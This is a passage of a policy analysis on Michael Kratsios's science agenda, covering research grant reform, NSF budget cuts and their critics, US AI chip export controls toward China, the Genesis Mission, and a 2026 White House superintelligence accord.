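- Long grants to promising people instead of specific projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, gives scientists roughly $10 million over seven years.
- X-Labs, an NSF programme for independent teams of full-time scientists and engineers, who receive money as they reach agreed milestones. They are meant for problems too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company.
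- A unit in each science agency to run controlled experiments on different ways of awarding grants.

Researchers found that the Howard Hughes scientists published high-impact work at nearly twice the rate of similarly accomplished people with federal grants. That is encouraging, but it's hard to separate the effect of freedom from the effects of generous funding and skill in choosing scientists. Kratsios gives no results from the research that golden tickets funded. This makes the units in his last proposal especially valuable, since they could test whether the other ideas work.

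| Bush's principle | What Kratsios does with it |
|---|---|
| The government pays for basic research | Keeps it |
| Universities and research institutes do most of the work | Calls universities "essential", but wants more money to go elsewhere |
| Funding is stable for years | Offers long grants to some scientists, with no commitment on total budgets |
| Scientists choose their own subjects | Keeps this for some institutes and fellowships, but wants elected officials to set more of the priorities |
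| The funding agency answers to the president and Congress | Keeps it, and wants closer political oversight |

Kratsios departs most from Bush on who chooses research subjects. He wrote that only those directly answerable to the political process can "prioritize among the many potential avenues of inquiry". Scientists would be free to "design and execute" the research that meets those priorities. He cited Bush in support of political accountability, and Bush did want politicians to oversee the agency, but he wanted scientists to decide what to study. On this question, Kratsios is closer to Kilgore and to the reasoning behind Truman's veto.

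### What happened to the money

On the evening of the Austin speech, the administration announced a freeze on $2.2 billion in funding for Harvard and another $60 million in contracts, after the university refused its demands on hiring and admissions. Bush had written his fourth condition to keep the government out of such matters. A federal judge ruled the freeze unlawful in September 2025, and the administration appealed. The NSF began cancelling grants within a week of the speech, starting with research on diversity and on misinformation.

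The president requests a budget, but Congress decides how much to appropriate. For fiscal year 2026, the administration requested $3.9 billion for the NSF, less than half its previous funding. Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, a cut of only a few percent. An appropriation does not guarantee that an agency will spend the money. In July 2026, Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, referred to recent "sweeping cuts" to the NSF's 2026 budget.

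The 2027 request was much like the one Congress had rejected. It would cut the NSF by 53 percent, NASA's science budget by 42 percent and the US Geological Survey by 37 percent, according to Eos. Physics World's *Critics deride US administration’s ‘golden age of science’ report* also reports a 15 percent cut to the Department of Energy's Office of Science and a 22 percent cut to all government research and development. That total presumably leaves out much defence research. Donovan accepts Kratsios's statement that the administration has proposed the largest research and development budget in history, but says most of it would go to the Defense Department. He writes that defence research tends to do little for long-term productivity and is therefore a weak remedy for stagnation.

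Cuts on this scale would also work against Kratsios's own reforms. He explains in his report that reviewers can tell good science from bad but struggle to identify exceptional work, and that their errors matter more when an agency can fund only one proposal in ten. With half the money, the NSF would have to reject many more proposals, and its panels would probably become more cautious.

### Critics and supporters

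Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy expert at the University of Michigan, told Physics World that Kratsios and Trump "want to destroy universities". The report does not support that. Kratsios wrote that universities remain essential for training scientists and pursuing fundamental questions, but argued that they should no longer receive nearly all of the government's support for such work. The Harvard freeze makes her suspicion easier to understand.

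Neal Lane, who directed the NSF from 1993 to 1998, said the administration could not credibly claim to support gold standard science "without peer review". He overstates the case, since unbiased peer review is one of Kratsios's principles and golden tickets still depend on expert reviewers to save unpopular ideas. A June 2026 proposal from the White House budget office is a better reason for worry. According to Eos, it would give political appointees the final say over scientific grants and let agencies end grants that no longer served their priorities. An official with no scientific training could then reject a popular idea.

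Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Eos that the report was really about weakening independence and accountability "in favor of empowering political appointees". Kratsios says he wants more accountability, but he means that science should answer to elected officials, while Jones means safeguards against misconduct and political pressure. She added that universities have well-established safeguards of this kind, which direct funding of individuals could bypass.

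The astrophysicist Keivan Stassun sat on the National Science Board, the NSF's governing body, until the administration dissolved it. He described the report as a plan for faster commercialisation that underinvests in the fundamental research behind it. Kratsios answers that companies now do far more basic research than Bush thought possible. They do, but as Donovan notes, mostly in areas close to their business, such as AI and quantum computing. Few companies would have paid someone to study the venom of the Gila monster, a desert lizard, before anyone knew it would lead to obesity treatments.

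At a hearing on 22 July 2026, Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of the House Science Committee, said that new initiatives "mean nothing" when agencies cancel grants midway and delay awards for months. Kratsios had himself complained about slow grants in Austin. He now recommends funding scientists for many years at a time, but a seven-year grant is worth much less if an official can end it after two.

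Supporters of reform say that more money alone would not solve the problem. A writer in City Journal, published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, argued that the government has relied mainly on grants to universities since the war, while the paperwork and the scale of research have grown enormously. Without reform, the writer argued, more funding for existing institutions will only produce "more of the same". The writer works at the Foundation for American Innovation and disclosed that Kratsios once sat on the think tank's board. But the writer also accepted that science will need money from Congress, and cited a Congressional Budget Office finding that new non-defence research spending can reduce the federal deficit over thirty years.

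## Artificial intelligence, exports and the rivalry with China

The administration spared AI and other emerging technologies from the research cuts it proposed for 2026, as Nextgov's *Inside OSTP’s ‘promote’ and ‘protect’ science and tech strategy* noted. By that summer AI was central to Kratsios's plans for science, energy and trade, whereas in his Austin speech it had been one item on a list.

### AI in the speech

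Kratsios mentioned AI in three lists: as a research priority, as an export alongside aerospace, and as infrastructure, like telecoms and the electricity grid, that allies should keep out of Chinese control. He also cited large language models as one of the few exceptions to his claim that progress had slowed. Trump's letter, less than three weeks earlier, had listed AI first among its three examples of critical technologies.

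Counting the word slightly understates its importance. The passage on export controls never mentions AI, but Kratsios told the Milken Institute in May 2025 that the "hottest topic" in export controls was high-end semiconductors, which companies use to train and run AI models. There, and in Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he explained much of what his strategy meant for AI:

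| Task in the Austin speech | What it means for AI |
|---|---|
| Promote: direct research money | Spend more on AI, and on AI as a tool for scientists |
| Promote: lighten regulation | Adapt existing rules for each use, such as medical diagnosis, instead of regulating AI as a whole |
| Promote: adopt and export | Get the military and banks to use American models, and sell chips, models and applications abroad |
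| Protect: guard research | Stop rivals from stealing the work of companies and universities |
| Protect: secure infrastructure | Keep Chinese technology out of American and allied networks |
| Protect: control exports | Keep the most advanced chips from China |

Kratsios emphasized adoption most. He said at the Milken Institute that a model could top every leaderboard, but "it really doesn't matter" if nobody uses it.

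### "Small yard, high fence"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used this phrase to describe a policy of strictly controlling a few technologies while leaving most trade with China alone. The best-known controls came in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them.

In Austin, Kratsios called the policy a failure and said the Biden administration had done a poor job of securing American technology, but he gave no examples. He was more specific at the Milken Institute, where he said Biden's officials had such an "intense fascination with export controls" that allies also struggled to buy American chips. He was probably referring to a January 2025 rule that gave about eighteen close allies nearly free access to AI chips and capped sales to most other countries. Trump's Commerce Department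 dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

This is a reasonable criticism of that rule, but it amounts to saying that the controls had become too broad. Biden's government also did more than impose restrictions. In 2022 Biden signed a law with $39 billion in subsidies for making chips in the United States. Kratsios's own later account also makes "failure" hard to accept. In October 2025 he told Statecraft that Americans had the best chips, models and applications in the world, and that China could not make enough chips to export any. He credited the first Trump administration's controls on chip-making machines, which did matter, but Biden's officials widened them considerably.

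### The lesson of Huawei

Kratsios's enthusiasm for exports comes from an earlier contest that the United States lost. When countries began building 5G mobile networks during Trump's first term, no American company made the advanced equipment. The alternatives to China's Huawei were Nokia and Ericsson, both from allied countries. Huawei had heavy state subsidies and sold its equipment cheaply to poorer countries and even to American allies. Kratsios, then US chief technology officer, travelled the world asking governments to remove Huawei's equipment or to pay more for a European supplier.

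He told Statecraft this had taught him that the best technology does not win automatically, because buyers care about price. It had also left the United States worried that Beijing might have hidden access to other countries' networks. He thought AI mattered even more, since governments would come to run health care and tax collection on it. This time Americans had the better product, and he thought that for "the next year or two" only they could supply everything from chips to applications.

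The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 turned this into policy. Kratsios was one of the three officials responsible for it. About 10,000 people and organisations had submitted comments. The plan contains nearly a hundred actions under three headings: faster innovation, more data centres and power plants, and exports. The same day, Trump signed three executive orders, on data centre permits, "woke AI" in government and AI exports. Two weeks later, Kratsios told Asian and Pacific ministers that the United States wanted to be "the global partner of choice", a phrase he had used in Austin (Kratsios (2025), *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*).

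Under the export order, groups of American companies assemble complete packages of chips, models and applications, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. The Commerce Department sets up the programme, and a committee led by the secretary of state promotes the packages abroad. Kratsios expected that work to begin in early 2026. In February he led the American delegation to a summit in India, where the United States offered its allies "sovereign AI technologies", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

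Statecraft asked Kratsios whether selling American AI to everyone was compatible with each country's sovereignty over AI. He answered that a government with sensitive data could run American software on its own territory, without sending anything to the United States. The buyer would then control its data, but would still depend on American companies for new chips and better models, and on Washington for permission to buy them. This dependence is much of the programme's appeal to Washington.

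The Huawei lesson applies less well to models than to chips. Anyone can download models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and run them without paying for a licence, so an American company can't undercut them on price. Kratsios himself warned at the Milken Institute that once China could make enough chips, it would offer them with DeepSeek's models, perhaps for free.

### Selling and withholding

Kratsios described the balance to Statecraft as getting American technology out "as much as possible" while slowing the adversary's access to "the very high-end stuff". For most countries these aims are largely compatible, because a chip sold to Japan doesn't help China unless it is diverted there. They conflict when the buyer is Chinese. A Chinese company that buys American chips may stay dependent on American suppliers and spend less on Chinese ones, but it can also use the chips to train models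 that compete with American models.

The government has changed its mind about this several times since the speech:

- **April 2025.** On the day after the speech, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, disclosed that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the earlier limits. The new requirement stopped sales.
- **July 2025.** The administration told Nvidia that it would grant the licences, a reversal described by Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales.
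- **December 2025.** Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's processing power, if the government received 25 percent. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to judge applications case by case, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse them.
- **May 2026.** The department confirmed that companies need a licence to sell advanced chips to any firm whose ultimate parent is based in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported that officials were worried about purchases through overseas subsidiaries. Others in the administration disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
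- **July 2026.** Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) carried the testimony).
- **November 2026.** The department issued a rule on chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

The November rule covers rented access to advanced AI chips. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explained that a Chinese company barred from buying an advanced Nvidia chip could still pay for time on one. The data centre's owner bought the chip legally in a third country, and the Chinese company used it over the internet. Under the new rule, the chip's seller will need a licence if the data centre provides significant computing power to firms in restricted countries.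 The rule takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for five more countries, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

In Austin, Kratsios had asked for "strict and simple" controls and for rules requiring sellers to know their customers. The rental rule closely follows the second request. It also puts a new burden on foreign data centres, which are among the customers the export programme is trying to win. That may be unavoidable, because a Chinese company might rent computing power from any large American-equipped data centre abroad.

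The record on China is harder to reconcile with the speech. Withholding Blackwell chips fits Kratsios's demand to protect "bleeding-edge technology", and defenders of the H200 decision can say that the H200 is an older chip. But he also said it was time to "stop helping a rival catch up", and an older chip can still help a rival a great deal. The control also isn't simple, since the government relaxes it in return for a share of the revenue and then applies it case by case.

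Critics disagree about whether the policy is too loose or too strict. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to 50 percent and pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Both men had money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Nvidia wanted Chinese customers.

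So far, too few H200s have reached China to speed up Chinese AI much or to keep Chinese companies loyal to Nvidia. Kessler described the number that had reached mainland China and Hong Kong by July as a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing had also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 in 2025. Huang's argument assumes that China will accept dependence on American chips if Washington allows it, but China's government seems determined not to.

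### The Genesis Mission

In his Austin speech, Kratsios described AI as an exception to stagnation, but by late 2025 he was presenting it as the cure. He told Statecraft that AI would probably be "the greatest unlock for science in the history of the world", and that the government's special contribution was data. Companies can train coding models on the vast amount of code online, he explained, but scientific data is scattered and often not public, and federal agencies hold a great deal of it.

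Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to make use of that data. Its goal is to double both the productivity and the impact of American research within ten years, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress. The Department of Energy is building a shared platform that gives researchers data, AI models and time on its supercomputers. They are to work on the causes of childhood cancer, laboratories where robots run the experiments, 150 petabytes of space data and faster design of nuclear weapon components, among other problems.

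Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues found research productivity in the chip industry falling by nearly that much annually, so Genesis would have to reverse a long decline quickly. It would also need an agreed way to measure success. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described the aim as doubling "R&D output", which is easier because a country can double output by employing twice as many researchers. The Institute for Progress asked the Department of Energy to choose challenges with quantifiable outcomes and urged Congress to insist on concrete goals.

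More than fifteen agencies committed the $5 billion, which covers datasets and research facilities as well as grants. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that Kratsios told Congress the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the Defense Department alone expected to commit more than $1.5 billion over two years.

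Much less has reached researchers. On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects, of which universities lead 168 and national laboratories 87 (Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026)). About $293 million was available for them, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*, or roughly 6 percent of the $5 billion. One project, on using AI to build and run nuclear plants, accounts for $60 million, leaving an average of about $840,000 for each of the others. Selection only opened negotiations, and the department could still withdraw. In October it added twelve larger awards worth $159 million, including one for a simulation of an experimental fusion machine, and counted 297 projects in the first year (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to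 Advance Super Intelligence* (2026)).

Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission at the department, said that the teams behind the October awards had "already demonstrated what is possible", but the announcement included no measure of how much faster they worked. Most of the projects were only a few months old, so it is too early to expect one. The mission has so far produced a platform, a list of problems and many grants, but there is no evidence yet that American science has become more productive.

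Whether the mission takes money from other research is disputed. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, Deborah Ross, a Democrat, welcomed the mission but warned that cuts to the department and the loss of its scientists would damage it, AIP reported. A year after the launch, Gil denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). His denial concerned only one department. If agencies across the government earmark $5 billion for AI while their total budgets shrink, other subjects will get less unless Congress adds money.

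Kratsios made AI for science one of the four pillars of his 2026 report and asked for full funding for the Genesis mission, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery*. That week he called the mission "the crown jewel of American AI for science" (ChinaTechNews' *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026)). In his April 2025 speech, he had described universities and national laboratories as the crown jewels.

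### Risk and the September 2026 accord

The Austin speech does not discuss the safety of AI. Kratsios came closest when he said that the Biden administration had been "led by a spirit of fear rather than promise", but he was talking about technology in general. The dangers he described came from China, regulation and complacency.

Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also called existential risk, the idea that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, an "ideological fixation" (CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). Axios (2025) pointed out that the United States might therefore be absent from any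 future agreement on handling AI disasters.

The following month, Statecraft asked Kratsios what he would say to people who were more worried about where AI was heading. He replied that no administration had been more committed to bringing the benefits of technology to Americans. He said that other countries were developing AI with very different values, and that Americans could not control what happened at home and expect the rest of the world to "play along". He therefore thought it better for the world to run on American AI.

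That is a serious argument against the United States slowing down alone. It doesn't address the fear that developers may lose control of very capable systems, because an American company could lose control as easily as a Chinese one. It is also an argument for an international agreement, if one could be enforced, since that is the usual way to make sure other countries slow down too. Kratsios rejected that route, arguing that centralised bureaucracies would hold back adoption and that each country should govern AI according to its own needs.

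The Security Council discussed AI again on 23 September 2026, with Kratsios attending. Amodei told members that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for countries to co-operate even when they compete (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). The United States again rejected international controls, while China called for shared governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Trump had rejected "globalist" control of AI the day before (Datoc, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

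A week later, on 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the new name for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

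The accord goes well beyond anything in the Austin speech. It is less of a break with the AI Action Plan, which had already asked the government to test advanced models for national security risks and to support research on controlling AI systems. It also leaves the main strategy unchanged, because it is a domestic agreement under which companies remain free to build and export. A company that ignored it would be breaking a promise to the president, but not a law. A week before the signing, Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, doubted that a new White House adviser would change the narrative on AI safety. The accord's effect will depend largely on the standards, which are due a month after the companies have to hire their auditors.
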